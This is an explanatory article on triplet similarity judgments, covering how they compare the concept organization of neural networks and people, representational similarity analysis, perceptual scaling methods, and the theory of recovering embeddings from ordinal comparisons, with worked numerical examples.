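# Triplet similarity judgments as a test of how neural networks organize concepts

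## What a triplet judgment is and how two similarity structures are compared

A triplet similarity judgment is a decision about which two of three things are most alike. Psychologists have collected such judgments for decades as evidence of how people organize concepts. Researchers now also use them to compare people with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) report that most people who see pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat choose the starfish as the odd one out. Most of the image models that their group at Google DeepMind examined chose the cat, apparently because they relied more on background colour and texture than on the kind of thing in the picture. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both people and models choose the cake.

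Thousands of triplet judgments over a common set of items begin to show whether a model groups things as people do, though a single judgment shows little. Accuracy at naming things is not enough to show this. Lampinen and Greff mention systems that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but fail to capture what a car has in common with an airplane.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. A network's representation of an item at a given layer is the list of numbers that encodes the item there. For a picture of a fox, the list may contain a thousand numbers or more, and no single number has to mean anything on its own. In a language model, a network that has learned to predict text, the representation of a word or passage at an internal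 layer is called a hidden state.

An embedding places items as points in a space so that similar items lie close together. Each point is given by a list of numbers that serve as its coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. A thousand numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but distance is calculated the same way. Researchers can take an embedding from a network's representations, and they can also construct one from people's answers alone.

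The pattern of distances among the points is the representational geometry. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) is about brains, but its account also applies to networks. The distances show which items a code separates and which it places close together. If cat, dog and lizard lie in a tight cluster far from fern, the code separates animals from plants but does little to separate one animal from another. A classifier's success would reveal less, because it can tell animals from plants under many different arrangements of the points.

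A similarity matrix represents the geometry as a table with a row and a column for each item, where each cell holds the similarity of one pair. The table is usually symmetric, so *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairwise similarities, or six for four items. Neuroscientists tend to record dissimilarities instead, with zeros down the diagonal.

Researchers most often use cosine similarity to fill in the table for a network. They multiply two representations number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling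 every number in one list doesn't change the similarity. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared cosine similarity with the plain sum of products on a large set of image models, and cosine similarity nearly always matched human choices at least as well.

### Two forms of the question

In an odd-one-out triplet, the respondent sees three items and picks the one least similar to the other two. In an anchored triplet, the respondent picks which of two items is more similar to a third, the anchor. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) treat the two framings as equivalent, and their check found that both produced embeddings with comparable structure. However, a single answer provides a different amount of information in each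 framing.

Suppose someone looks at cat, dog and lizard and picks the lizard. That answer places cat and dog closer together than either is to the lizard, which amounts to two anchored comparisons:

- with cat as the anchor, dog is closer than lizard;
- with dog as the anchor, cat is closer than lizard.

Choosing the lizard as the odd one out leaves open whether it is closer to the cat or to the dog. An anchored answer gives only one comparison. It has two possible values and so conveys at most one bit, while an odd-one-out answer has three and can convey up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

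Anchored questions have the advantage that they can reveal contradictory judgments when each of the three items is used as the anchor in turn. Someone might judge cat to be more similar to dog than to lizard, dog more similar to lizard than to cat, and lizard more similar to cat than to dog. No table with a single similarity score for each pair could produce those answers. An odd-one-out question can't reveal this kind of conflict because it collects only one choice for the three items.

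A random answer matches a given human answer one time in three on an odd-one-out triplet, but one time in two on an anchored one. An agreement of 50 percent is therefore well above chance in the odd-one-out form but no better than chance in the anchored form, so comparing scores across studies requires knowing which form each study used.

In the older method, people rate similarity on a numerical scale, such as how similar a cat and a dog are from 1 to 7. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues prefer triplets because ratings require different people to interpret the scale in the same way, and one person's 5 may be another's 7. They also note that ratings require people to judge how strong a similarity is, when they may only be able to tell which of several similarities is strongest. A choice among three items avoids both requirements, though it still depends on what a person happens to attend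 to.

The drawback of triplet choices is that they do not directly give a similarity matrix. As *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains, researchers must first learn an embedding that accounts for the choices and then calculate the matrix from it. In the multi-arrangement task, another common procedure, people drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect their similarity. This gives distances more directly, but the two multi-arrangement datasets that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used covered only 118 and 144 images, with 20 participants each.

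*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a triplet question has no correct answer. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues contrast cat, dog and candelabra, where the choice is obvious, with knife, table and candelabra, where each pair has something in common. A knife and a table go together at dinner, a table and a candelabra furnish a room, and a knife and a candelabra may both be metal. People disagree on triplets like the second, so no predictor can match every human answer. Researchers therefore judge a model against the best attainable score, called the noise ceiling.

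### Three sources of answers

Triplet answers can come from three sources, which provide different kinds of evidence. Reports on this subject often refer to a model's "choices" or "judgments" without specifying the source.

Human choices are participants' responses to images or words, while stated choices are a language model's text replies to the question given as text. Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 stated choices from each of 77 models. They asked "Which item is most similar to item_x: item_y or item_z?", filled in the names of real objects, and told the model to reply with only the item's name. They sent each question separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

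Researchers can compute a model's choice from its representations without asking it a question. In the procedure of Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, the researcher feeds three images through the network one at a time, takes the representation of each at some layer, and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair. The most similar pair counts as the match, and the remaining image is the odd one out. The model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which people chose the same image. The paper sensibly puts the networks' "judgments" in quotation marks. Popular accounts use looser language. Lampinen and Greff, for example, describe "asking both humans and models" to pick an image, though the vision models in their article turn pictures into points and do not answer questions.

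The difference matters because computed and stated choices depend on different decisions by the researcher. A computed choice depends on the layer and the similarity measure. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that earlier layers matched people less well than the last ones, and for one class of models they tried two of the final layers and reported the better result. A stated choice depends on the wording of the question, the settings for sampling the reply, and whether the model was trained to follow instructions. For models without that training, Studdiford and colleagues added "Answer:" after the question to prompt a reply.

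Studdiford and colleagues preferred stated choices to hidden states because nobody has a general method for finding which part of a language model carries its knowledge of concepts, so comparing hidden states across model families may compare unlike things. Giving people and models nearly the same test avoids that problem, but it leaves the inside of the model unexamined, and similar answers need not come from similar internal workings. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of the field by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which work in very different ways but return the same sorted list. It is safer to infer a difference between two systems when their answers differ, though the difference may lie either in the representations or in the step that leads from representation to answer.

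Researchers can observe people's answers but must infer their representations, whereas they can observe both in a language model. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) build one similarity matrix from a model's answers and another from its hidden states. The two matrices could differ, so a finding that a language model "agrees with people" is incomplete unless it specifies which matrix the researchers compared with the human data.

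### Representational similarity analysis

Odd-one-out accuracy compares two systems one triplet at a time. The other standard approach, which came from neuroscience, compares whole similarity matrices. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models to one another. Measurements from these sources are hard to compare directly. A brain scanner records from small blocks of tissue, an electrode may record from a single cell, and a computational model has its own units. Nobody knows which block corresponds to which cell or unit, and the correspondence between two species, or even two people, is just as unclear.

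They compared dissimilarity matrices instead of comparing the activity patterns directly. If a monkey and a person look at the same pictures, the pictures label the rows and columns of both matrices, so the matrices can be compared cell by cell. The same method works for two networks whose representations have different lengths, or for a network and a group of human participants. The idea is older than its use on brains. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues trace it to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970, which compared the relations among items in one system with the relations among the same items in another.

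Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of items and record each system's response to every item. The response may be brain activity, a layer of a network, or behaviour.
2. For each system, calculate the similarity of every pair of items and enter it in a matrix. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a popular measure of dissimilarity, 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. It is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites.
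3. Take the cells on one side of the diagonal in each matrix, write them out as two lists in the same order, and correlate the lists. The result is the RSA score.
4. Estimate how large a score could arise by accident. The usual method shuffles the item labels of one matrix many times and recalculates the correlation each time. It shuffles whole items because the cells are not independent of each other: moving one item changes its similarity to all the rest.

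Step 3 can use different kinds of correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's measures only how closely they agree on the order of the pairs, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that researchers often use it when they have no reason to expect a straight line. That is a reasonable precaution when one matrix comes from people and the other from cosine similarities, since a step from 0.2 to 0.3 may not mean the same in both. However, *Comparing RDMs*, part of the documentation for the widely available RSA package rsatoolbox, warns that the standard version of Spearman's correlation favours matrices in which many pairs share a rank, and it recommends variants that correct for this.

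Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used both RSA and odd-one-out accuracy. For the multi-arrangement data, they built the network's matrix by correlating its activations for each pair of images, then computed the Spearman correlation between that matrix and the human one. To apply RSA to triplet data, researchers must first fit an embedding to the human choices. Odd-one-out accuracy can be computed directly from the choices.

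### A worked example with four items

The two kinds of score can disagree about the same data, as the invented figures below show. The figures give the similarity of every pair among cat, dog, lizard and fern for people and for two imaginary models.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| cat–lizard | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| dog–lizard | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
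| lizard–fern | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| cat–fern | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dog–fern | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Model A departs from people mainly in putting the lizard close to the fern, as an image model might if both pictures were green. To calculate its Spearman correlation with people, rank the six pairs from most to least similar in each column. Lizard–fern is fourth for people and second for Model A, and this pushes cat–lizard and dog–lizard down by one place each. The other three pairs keep their ranks. With *d* for the difference in rank and *m* for the number of pairs, the formula is

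ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).

The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. In this field, that would look like strong agreement.

Four items form four possible odd-one-out triplets. For cat, dog and lizard, the lizard is the odd one out for both people and Model A. For cat, dog and fern, it is the fern for both. For cat, lizard and fern, people pair the cat with the lizard and leave out the fern, but the closest pair in Model A is the lizard and the fern, so the cat is the odd one out. Similarly, for dog, lizard and fern, people leave out the fern, but the dog is the odd one out in Model A. People and Model A therefore agree on 2 of the 4 triplets, compared with an average of 1.33 for random guessing.

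In the correlation, the lizard–fern error is one misplaced pair out of six. The odd-one-out score depends only on which pair is rated most similar in each triplet. Lizard–fern appears in two of the four triplets, and Model A rates it so high that it is the most similar pair in both.

Model B instead reverses the order of the three pairs that contain the fern, all of which people consider very dissimilar. None of those pairs is the most similar pair in any triplet, so Model B agrees with people on all four triplets. But its Spearman correlation is 0.77, lower than Model A's.

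*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses another score, which defines the alignment of two systems as the share of all anchored triplets on which they give the same answer. Four items make twelve anchored triplets, three for each anchor. Model A's answers differ from people's on two triplets, both with the lizard as anchor, and Model B's differ on three, all with the fern as anchor.

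| Agreement with people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Odd-one-out triplets | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Anchored triplets | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Model A scores higher on two of the measures and Model B on two others. Model B is surely more human-like in which things it groups together, since its only errors are about how distant a fern is from three different animals. Spearman's correlation and the anchored score give these errors as much weight as errors about close relatives. Someone who cares about the whole ordering, including distant pairs, would have reason to prefer these two measures.

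Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which one system devotes 99 percent of its units to signal A and 1 percent to signal B, and another does the reverse. A regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's would score them as identical, because each contains both signals. RSA would score them as very dissimilar, because the distances in each depend almost entirely on a different signal. The survey recommends using several measures where possible and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

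In practice, the measures are often correlated. Studdiford and colleagues scored 77 language models mainly by Procrustes R², the share of variance in the human embedding that a model's embedding explains after the best rotation, scaling and shift. RSA scores for the same models correlated highly with R². But both measures compare whole arrangements of points, so a count of matching triplets could still rank the models differently.

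## Measuring sensory scales with triplets

Psychologists have long used triplet judgments to study how a physical quantity, such as the contrast of a pattern or the slant of a surface, relates to what a person perceives. Researchers can measure the physical quantity, *s*, with an instrument, but they have to infer the perceived magnitude, ψ(*s*), from people's responses. The scaling function links the two. If it is a straight line, equal physical steps look equal. If it flattens towards the top, a step from 80 to 90 percent contrast looks smaller than a step from 10 to 20 percent.

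In 1860, the German physicist Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensation by adding up the smallest changes an observer can notice at each level, treating each change as an equal unit. *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* (Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent, 2026) shows that this sum can mislead, because whether someone notices a small change depends on both the steepness of the scaling function and noise, the variation in what a person perceives when the same stimulus is repeated. A straight function with fast-growing noise can produce the same noticeable changes as a flattening function with slower-growing noise. Asking observers to put a number on what they see can also mislead, because a person may perceive equal steps but use numbers unevenly.

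### Triads and difference scaling

The method of triads, which the psychologist Warren Torgerson set out in 1958, uses anchored triplets, and the differences between the stimuli can be large enough to see easily. The hard part is turning the answers into a scale. One older technique, nonmetric multidimensional scaling, ranks all pairs of stimuli by dissimilarity and then looks for points whose distances keep that ranking. Fifty stimuli form 1,225 pairs, and Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2020), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, estimate that sorting them takes about 12,570 triplets. Ordinal embedding, which fits the points directly to whatever answers are available, needs about 570 for a two-dimensional map of the same stimuli.

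Maximum likelihood difference scaling, or difference scaling for short, dates from 2003 and became popular in vision science. In its three-stimulus form, the observer sees stimuli in physical order, *s*₁ < *s*₂ < *s*₃, and reports whether the lower or the upper gap looks larger. This amounts to an anchored triplet with the middle stimulus as the anchor. The model of the observer is

Δ = [ψ(*s*₃) − ψ(*s*₂)] − [ψ(*s*₂) − ψ(*s*₁)] + ε,

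where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The observer picks the upper gap when Δ is above zero. A computer then searches for the scale values and the σ that make the recorded answers most probable, with the lowest stimulus fixed at 0 and the highest at 1.

Suppose the three perceived values are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. The lower gap is 0.5 and the upper gap is 0.3, so Δ is −0.2 before noise. The observer picks the upper gap about 2 percent of the time if σ is 0.1, and about 31 percent of the time if σ is 0.4. The frequency of inconsistent answers therefore indicates how unequal the gaps are relative to the noise. The method also works when the stimuli are easy to tell apart. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* contrasts this with Louis Thurstone's older paired-comparison model, which can estimate the distance between two stimuli only if people sometimes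 confuse which is stronger.

Difference scaling assumes that perceived magnitude lies along a single line, that the noise is equally large everywhere on that line, and that the perceived gap between two stimuli equals the difference between their perceived magnitudes. Any of these assumptions could fail. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022) questions the third, because a large difference may look smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up, and the standard model cannot represent this.

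Aguilar and colleagues tested the assumption about noise by simulation. They chose a true scaling function, generated answers from an artificial observer, and checked whether difference scaling recovered the function. Each simulated experiment had 10 stimuli, which form 120 ordered triads, and the observer judged every triad 10 times. The functions were a logarithm and seven power laws, *s*^α, with α from 0.33 to 3. Some combinations of function and noise gave identical just noticeable differences, so Fechner's method could not have separated them. Difference scaling could mostly separate them, because noise that averages to zero cancels out of the expected value of Δ and leaves only the shape of the function.

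The method was inaccurate for steeply accelerating functions when the noise was large and grew with the stimulus. At the highest noise level shown, the typical error was between 4.6 and 6.0 percent of the scale for straight and flattening functions, but 16.4 percent for the steeply accelerating function with α = 3. Its estimated curve dipped below zero at the low end, where the true curve was nearly flat.

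### Simulations with one and two dimensions

Haghiri and colleagues used the same strategy to compare difference scaling with ordinal embedding. They placed stimuli at even steps between 0 and 1, converted them to perceived values with a known function, added noise, and let a simulated observer answer from the noisy values. In each comparison, every method received the same number of answers, which ranged from 10% to 100% of the number of ordered triads. The main score was triplet error, the share of answers that contradict the distances in the fitted embedding.

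Difference scaling did slightly better than ordinal embedding on an S-shaped function that always rises. The methods performed about equally on a curve that changes direction partway, though difference scaling did a little worse when there were few answers.

That second result depends on a generous assumption about the observer. For difference scaling, the simulated observer compared signed gaps, so any drop in perceived magnitude counted as smaller than any rise. A person asked "which pair differs more?" would presumably ignore the sign and report a big drop as a big difference. Difference scaling might do much worse on such answers.

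The methods differed clearly when the true scale needed two dimensions. Wavelength is a single number, but people see short-wavelength violet as similar to long-wavelength red, so the colours of the spectrum form a circle. Haghiri and colleagues used a two-dimensional map of 14 colours, built from similarity data that Gösta Ekman published in 1954, as the true scale. With the largest set of answers, the triplet error was about 0.22 for one-dimensional embeddings and about 0.14 for two-dimensional ones. Difference scaling cannot produce a two-dimensional map. Nonmetric multidimensional scaling can, but with noisy data it put some of the colours out of order, while ordinal embedding came close to the original circle.

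### Slanted surfaces and distorted landscapes

Haghiri and colleagues reanalysed human judgments of a single physical variable, slant. Eight observers had judged pictures of a flat, dotted surface that tilted away from them by 0 to 70 degrees, in steps of 10. These eight angles give only 56 ordered triads, so each observer could answer all of them several times. Difference scaling and ordinal embedding predicted held-out answers about equally well, and most of the curves they produced looked alike.

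For two observers, though, ordinal embedding gave a curve that fell before it rose, while difference scaling gave one that mostly rose. Haghiri and colleagues attribute this to the problem of signed gaps. Aguilar and colleagues list slant among the few sensory scales that accelerate. Their simulations produced false dips for accelerating scales, but they did not simulate ordinal embedding. The dip could be a real feature of how those two people see slant or a by-product of fitting.

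Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022) raised a more basic doubt about the same data in *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy*. They fitted maps with one dimension, then two, and so on, until another dimension no longer gave a statistically significant improvement in predicting held-out answers. Although only the slant had varied, this procedure gave one dimension for only three of the eight observers. It gave two dimensions for four observers and three for the remaining one.

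The extra dimensions are probably not an artifact of the procedure. In 81 simulations where the number of dimensions was known, the procedure found the right number 73 percent of the time and underestimated it in the rest. Künstle and colleagues suggest that observers used several cues, such as the size, shape and density of the dots, and perhaps switched between them. Each simulated observer used one fixed map, so the simulations do not show how well the procedure works for a person who switches between cues.

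Haghiri and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one dimension was clearly too few. They made 100 distorted versions of a landscape photograph by varying three settings of a distortion program: the strength of the distortion, the fineness of its grain, and how much local structure survived. Three participants each received 6,000 anchored triplets, picked at random from the 485,100 possible with 100 images.

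In one dimension, difference scaling had an error above 0.25 for every participant, much higher than that of ordinal embedding. A second dimension improved the ordinal embeddings for all three participants, and a third helped at most one. Künstle and colleagues later also found two dimensions for two participants and three for the other. So at least two participants did not perceive the three settings as three separate kinds of change.

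The best embeddings still got about 15 percent of held-out answers wrong. To see how much of this error was unavoidable, Haghiri and colleagues showed each participant 2,000 triplets three times. Participants contradicted themselves on 9 to 11 percent of the triplets, so the researchers took 10 percent as a natural lower limit for the error.

That limit looks too high. If a person gives the less common answer to a triplet with probability *q*, three independent answers disagree with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). A perfect predictor errs with probability *q*, which is never more than 2*q*(1 − *q*). The lowest possible error is therefore at most two thirds of the disagreement rate, or about 6 to 7 percent here, and the embeddings were further from this minimum than the paper suggests.

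Ordinal embedding has its own weaknesses. The researcher has to choose the number of dimensions, the fitting can settle on a poor solution, and the map's axes have no built-in meaning. In 2020 there was also no established way to estimate a margin of error for the points. *Effect or artifact?*, a later conference abstract, proposes refitting the scale to many random resamples of the answers and checking how far the points move.

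### Thirty-six dimensions of materials

Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, applied anchored triplets to materials, a domain with no single underlying physical variable. They collected three close-up photographs of each of 200 materials, such as algae, brass, rubber and zinc, for a total of 600 images. Online participants' choices depended on the alternatives. For example, people matched chrome with moonstone when the other option was paper, but not when it was tin. Schmidt and colleagues therefore defined the similarity of two images as the probability that people match them, averaged over all possible third images.

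About 5,000 people gave 1.87 million answers, covering only 1.74 percent of the possible triplets. To estimate the rest, the researchers adapted SPoSE, a method that gives every image a score of zero or more on each dimension and penalises scores above zero, so that an image keeps only the dimensions that help predict the answers. They began with 90 dimensions, but 54 shrank to almost nothing during fitting, leaving 36.

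The model picked the same image as the participant 71.86 percent of the time on answers not used to fit it, against 50 percent for guessing. The researchers estimated the noise ceiling at 73.84 percent by collecting 60 answers to each of 1,200 triplets. The model covered 91.7 percent of the distance between chance and this ceiling. This is a strong result for a model of the average person, but the low ceiling means that people often disagreed about materials.

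Predicting single choices does not establish that the 36 dimensions are the right description, so Schmidt and colleagues tested the embedding in several other ways:

- They refitted the model 50 times from different random starting values. For 28 of the 36 dimensions, the average correlation with the closest match in the new fits was above 0.90.
- They removed 18 percent of the materials at random, which took out about 45 percent of the training answers. The reproducibility of the dimensions fell by only 0.07 on average.
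- For 60 of the images, they collected answers to every possible triplet and built a similarity matrix without any model. It correlated at 0.90 with the model's matrix. After allowing for noise in the human data, the model explained about 83 percent of the variance.
- They asked 20 new people to name each dimension from sample images. Common names included "mineral", "viscous", "metallic" and "grainy".
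- They trained a regression to predict an image's 36 scores from the activations of CLIP, a neural network trained on images and captions. For 48 new images, the resulting similarities correlated at 0.79 with fresh human judgments.

The comparison with the complete matrix is probably the most informative of these checks, because it tests the model against similarities obtained without SPoSE. The refits show that the result was not an accident of the starting values, but they do not show that people have 36 dimensions in mind, since the number also depends on the strength of the penalty and the choice of pictures. For example, the collection contains many minerals because English has many names for them, and more images had a score on the "mineral" dimension than on any other. Far fewer dimensions mattered for any one image, since keeping only its 5 to 9 strongest preserved 95 to 99 percent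 of the model's predictive performance.

### What a physical variable adds

Researchers studying slant or colour know something about how the stimuli are ordered before anyone judges them. A surface at 30 degrees lies between surfaces at 20 and 40, and neighbouring wavelengths should be close together on the map. When Künstle and colleagues derived triplets from ratings of 36 hues, they recovered two dimensions for each of the three observers they examined, as the colour circle predicts. A map that scattered neighbouring wavelengths would have suggested a fault in the data or the fitting. But the physical variable does not determine the shape of the scale. Hue has more than one dimension even though wavelength has only one, and the extra dimensions of slant may well be real.

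A scale can also be checked by using it to predict how the same people will perform another task. *What Fechner could not do* derived brightness scales from comparisons of pairs and used them to predict how the same participants would adjust one patch to match another. The predictions were as accurate as the variability of the matches allowed, and they reproduced differences between individuals.

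Some sensory scaling with triplets is possible without a physical variable. In *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*, Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2025) generated ten gradually changing pictures of each of 108 scenes, such as a fish on a coral reef. They first ordered each set with a computer measure of image similarity, then collected triplet judgments from 1,113 people. The order from the human judgments correlated with the computer's order at 0.73. In a separate memory test, people more often confused pictures that were close together on the scale from the triplet judgments.

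Concepts lack even a rough physical ordering. No instrument can show that a dog belongs between a cat and a lizard, so researchers can't use a measurement to tell whether a surprising map of animals reflects how people think or a flaw in the method. They can still invent a map of concepts, simulate answers from it and test whether an algorithm recovers it. This tests the algorithm under the assumptions built into the simulated observer, which real people may not meet.

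## Recovering a map from comparisons alone

A triplet answer shows which of two distances is shorter, but not by how much. A large set of answers can still determine the distances almost completely, apart from the unit of measurement. Each new item adds comparisons that further restrict where the earlier items can be.

### An example on a line

If *a* is at 0, *b* is at 1, and *c* is somewhere to the right of *b*, then *a* is always closer to *b* than to *c*, and *c* is always closer to *b* than to *a*. The triplets anchored at *a* and *c* therefore don't help locate *c*. The triplet anchored at *b* can narrow the position. If *b* is closer to *a* than to *c*, then 1 < *c* − 1, so *c* > 2. This sets no upper limit on *c*, which could be at 2.1 or 2,000.

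Now add *d* between *b* and *c*, with three more answers:

- *b* is closer to *d* than to *a*, so *d* − 1 < 1, which gives *d* < 2;
- *d* is closer to *b* than to *c*, so *d* − 1 < *c* − *d*, which gives *c* > 2*d* − 1;
- *d* is closer to *c* than to *a*, so *c* − *d* < *d*, which gives *c* < 2*d*.

Since *c* < 2*d* and *d* < 2, *c* must be less than 4. It can be anywhere between 2 and 4. If *c* is at 3, for example, *d* can be anywhere between 1.5 and 2. The answers to the other eight anchored triplets follow from the order of the items along the line, so they add no further constraints.

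A fifth item narrows the range of *c* again, still without any measured distances. Suppose *e* lies between *b* and *d*, and is closer to *b* than to *d* and closer to *c* than to *a*. Then *e* < (1 + *d*)/2, which is less than 1.5, and *c* < 2*e*, so *c* is now between 2 and 3.

### When the answers determine the map

The psychologist Roger Shepard argued in 1966 that comparisons of distance determine the arrangement of items when the items fill a space without gaps. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) points out that he tacitly assumed any other map consistent with the comparisons would also fill the whole space, and proves the result without that assumption.

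Real experiments use a finite number of items. The claim remained a conjecture for this case until *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved that a complete set of comparisons approximately determines the positions of a large but finite set of points. These comparisons could involve four different items, as in "is *a* closer to *b* than *c* is to *d*?" *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) simplified the proof and extended it to anchored triplets.

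The argument is easiest to follow in a plane. If two maps agree on every triplet answer, then two points equally far from an anchor in one map must be equally far from it in the other, since neither is closer. An equilateral triangle therefore stays equilateral. Two equilateral triangles that share a side form a diamond, whose centre is the midpoint between its two far corners. The diamond keeps its shape in the other map, so midpoints stay midpoints. Repeatedly halving a line then fixes every point along it. A map that preserves midpoints and equal distances must be a shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly stretched copy of the original.

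Those four changes are the only ones that triplet answers can't detect. Without scale, the answers can show that two groups of people arrange animals differently, but not that one group sees all animals as more alike than the other does. Researchers rotate and rescale embeddings before comparing them, as in Procrustes R², because triplet answers determine neither orientation nor scale.

The theorem requires the items to come from a bounded, connected region that has some thickness in every dimension of the map, and to fill that region more and more densely as their number grows. The accuracy depends on ε, the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest item. Arias-Castro showed that the error is at most proportional to ε for four-item comparisons. For triplets, he could show only that it is at most proportional to the square root of ε, and only for regions with a reasonably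 smooth boundary.

These rates are of little use for concepts, because in many dimensions the gaps between items shrink very slowly as items are added. For *n* evenly spread items in *d* dimensions, the gaps are proportional to *n*^(−1/*d*). In 30 dimensions, halving them would take 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as many items.

Much more is known about one dimension. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, considered items between 0 and 1, with one at each end and no place further than α from an item. They proved that any other map with the same triplet answers matches the original, after shifting, flipping and rescaling, to within

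2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2).

If α is 0.01, no item is out of place by more than about 0.16. If α is 0.001, the limit is about 0.023.

Their proof repeats the reasoning of the line example. Triplets show which of three items lies between the others, so both maps have the same order along the line. The first item past the midpoint is closer to 1 than to 0, so it is past the midpoint in both maps. The same reasoning applies to each half, each quarter and so on. Every halving adds a little error, and about log₂(1/α) halvings are enough.

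Ellenberg and Jain also showed that this rate is nearly the best possible, using sets of whole numbers in which no number lies exactly halfway between two others. Because no comparison in such a set is a tie, every item can move slightly without changing an answer. They could not say whether the square-root rate is the best possible in higher dimensions.

They also show by example why the region must be connected. Half the items lie between −0.1 and 0.1 on a line, and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. Moving the second group 1,000 units to the right changes no triplet answer. People will reliably say that red is more like blue than like a bird, but on a line we cannot tell from such answers whether the bird is ten or ten thousand times further from red than blue is.

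Concepts often fall into clumps, such as animals, tools and foods. The distances within a clump may then be much better determined than the distances between clumps, even though both look equally precise on the finished map.

### How many answers a map needs

The theorems above assume that every possible question has an answer. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 anchored triplets, or 1,024,128 for 128 items. In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, Jamieson and Nowak asked how few of these are enough to recover the map.

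Suppose the map is built one item at a time, and *k* items already have known positions when a new one arrives. The answers about the new item must at least determine how the *k* items rank by distance from it. For any two of the old items, a boundary halfway between them separates the places closer to one from the places closer to the other. In a plane, these boundaries are straight lines that together divide the plane into cells, and all places in a cell give the same ranking.

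There are far fewer cells than conceivable rankings. Ten items can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but their boundaries cut a plane into at most 916 cells. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining cells, so finding the right one takes at least 10 answers, compared with 22 if every ranking were possible. In *d* dimensions the number of cells grows roughly as *k*^(2*d*), and its logarithm as *d* log *k*. Adding this up over all *n* items gives a minimum proportional to

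*d* · *n* · log *n*.

For 128 items in 30 dimensions, the rule gives 128 × 30 × log₂(128) = 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 answers. That is 2.6 percent of all possible triplets, or seven answers for each of the map's 3,840 coordinates. The argument establishes only how the number grows, so 26,880 is a convention rather than a threshold. With natural logarithms, the rule would give about 18,600.

Whether this many answers are enough depends on how the researcher chooses the questions and how exact the map must be. Jamieson and Nowak conjectured that a number proportional to the rule is enough if a computer asks only questions whose answers it cannot yet infer. Their simulations with up to 30 items in one to three dimensions fitted the conjecture. For questions picked at random, they proved that settling every triplet exactly takes a number of questions proportional to *n*³, or nearly all of them. This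 is because a new item's cell has only a few boundaries, and a random sample is unlikely to include the comparisons that form them.

Random questions do much better if the map only has to be approximately right. In *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019) took datasets with known positions, generated error-free answers to random triplets, and tried to recover the positions. With fewer than half as many answers as the rule gives, most of the recovered maps were no better than random. The error dropped sharply between half the rule's number and the full number, and twice that number, which would be 53,760 answers for 128 items in 30 dimensions, gave good maps. The unsettled triplets are mostly near-ties, which matter little for the overall arrangement.

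### What errors reveal

People's answers contain errors. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, asked online workers questions such as whether the letter *e* is more similar to *i* or to *p*. Two workers agreed on a random triplet only 58 percent of the time, the rate expected if every triplet split people 70 to 30. The map recovered from their answers still captured the difference between vowels and consonants.

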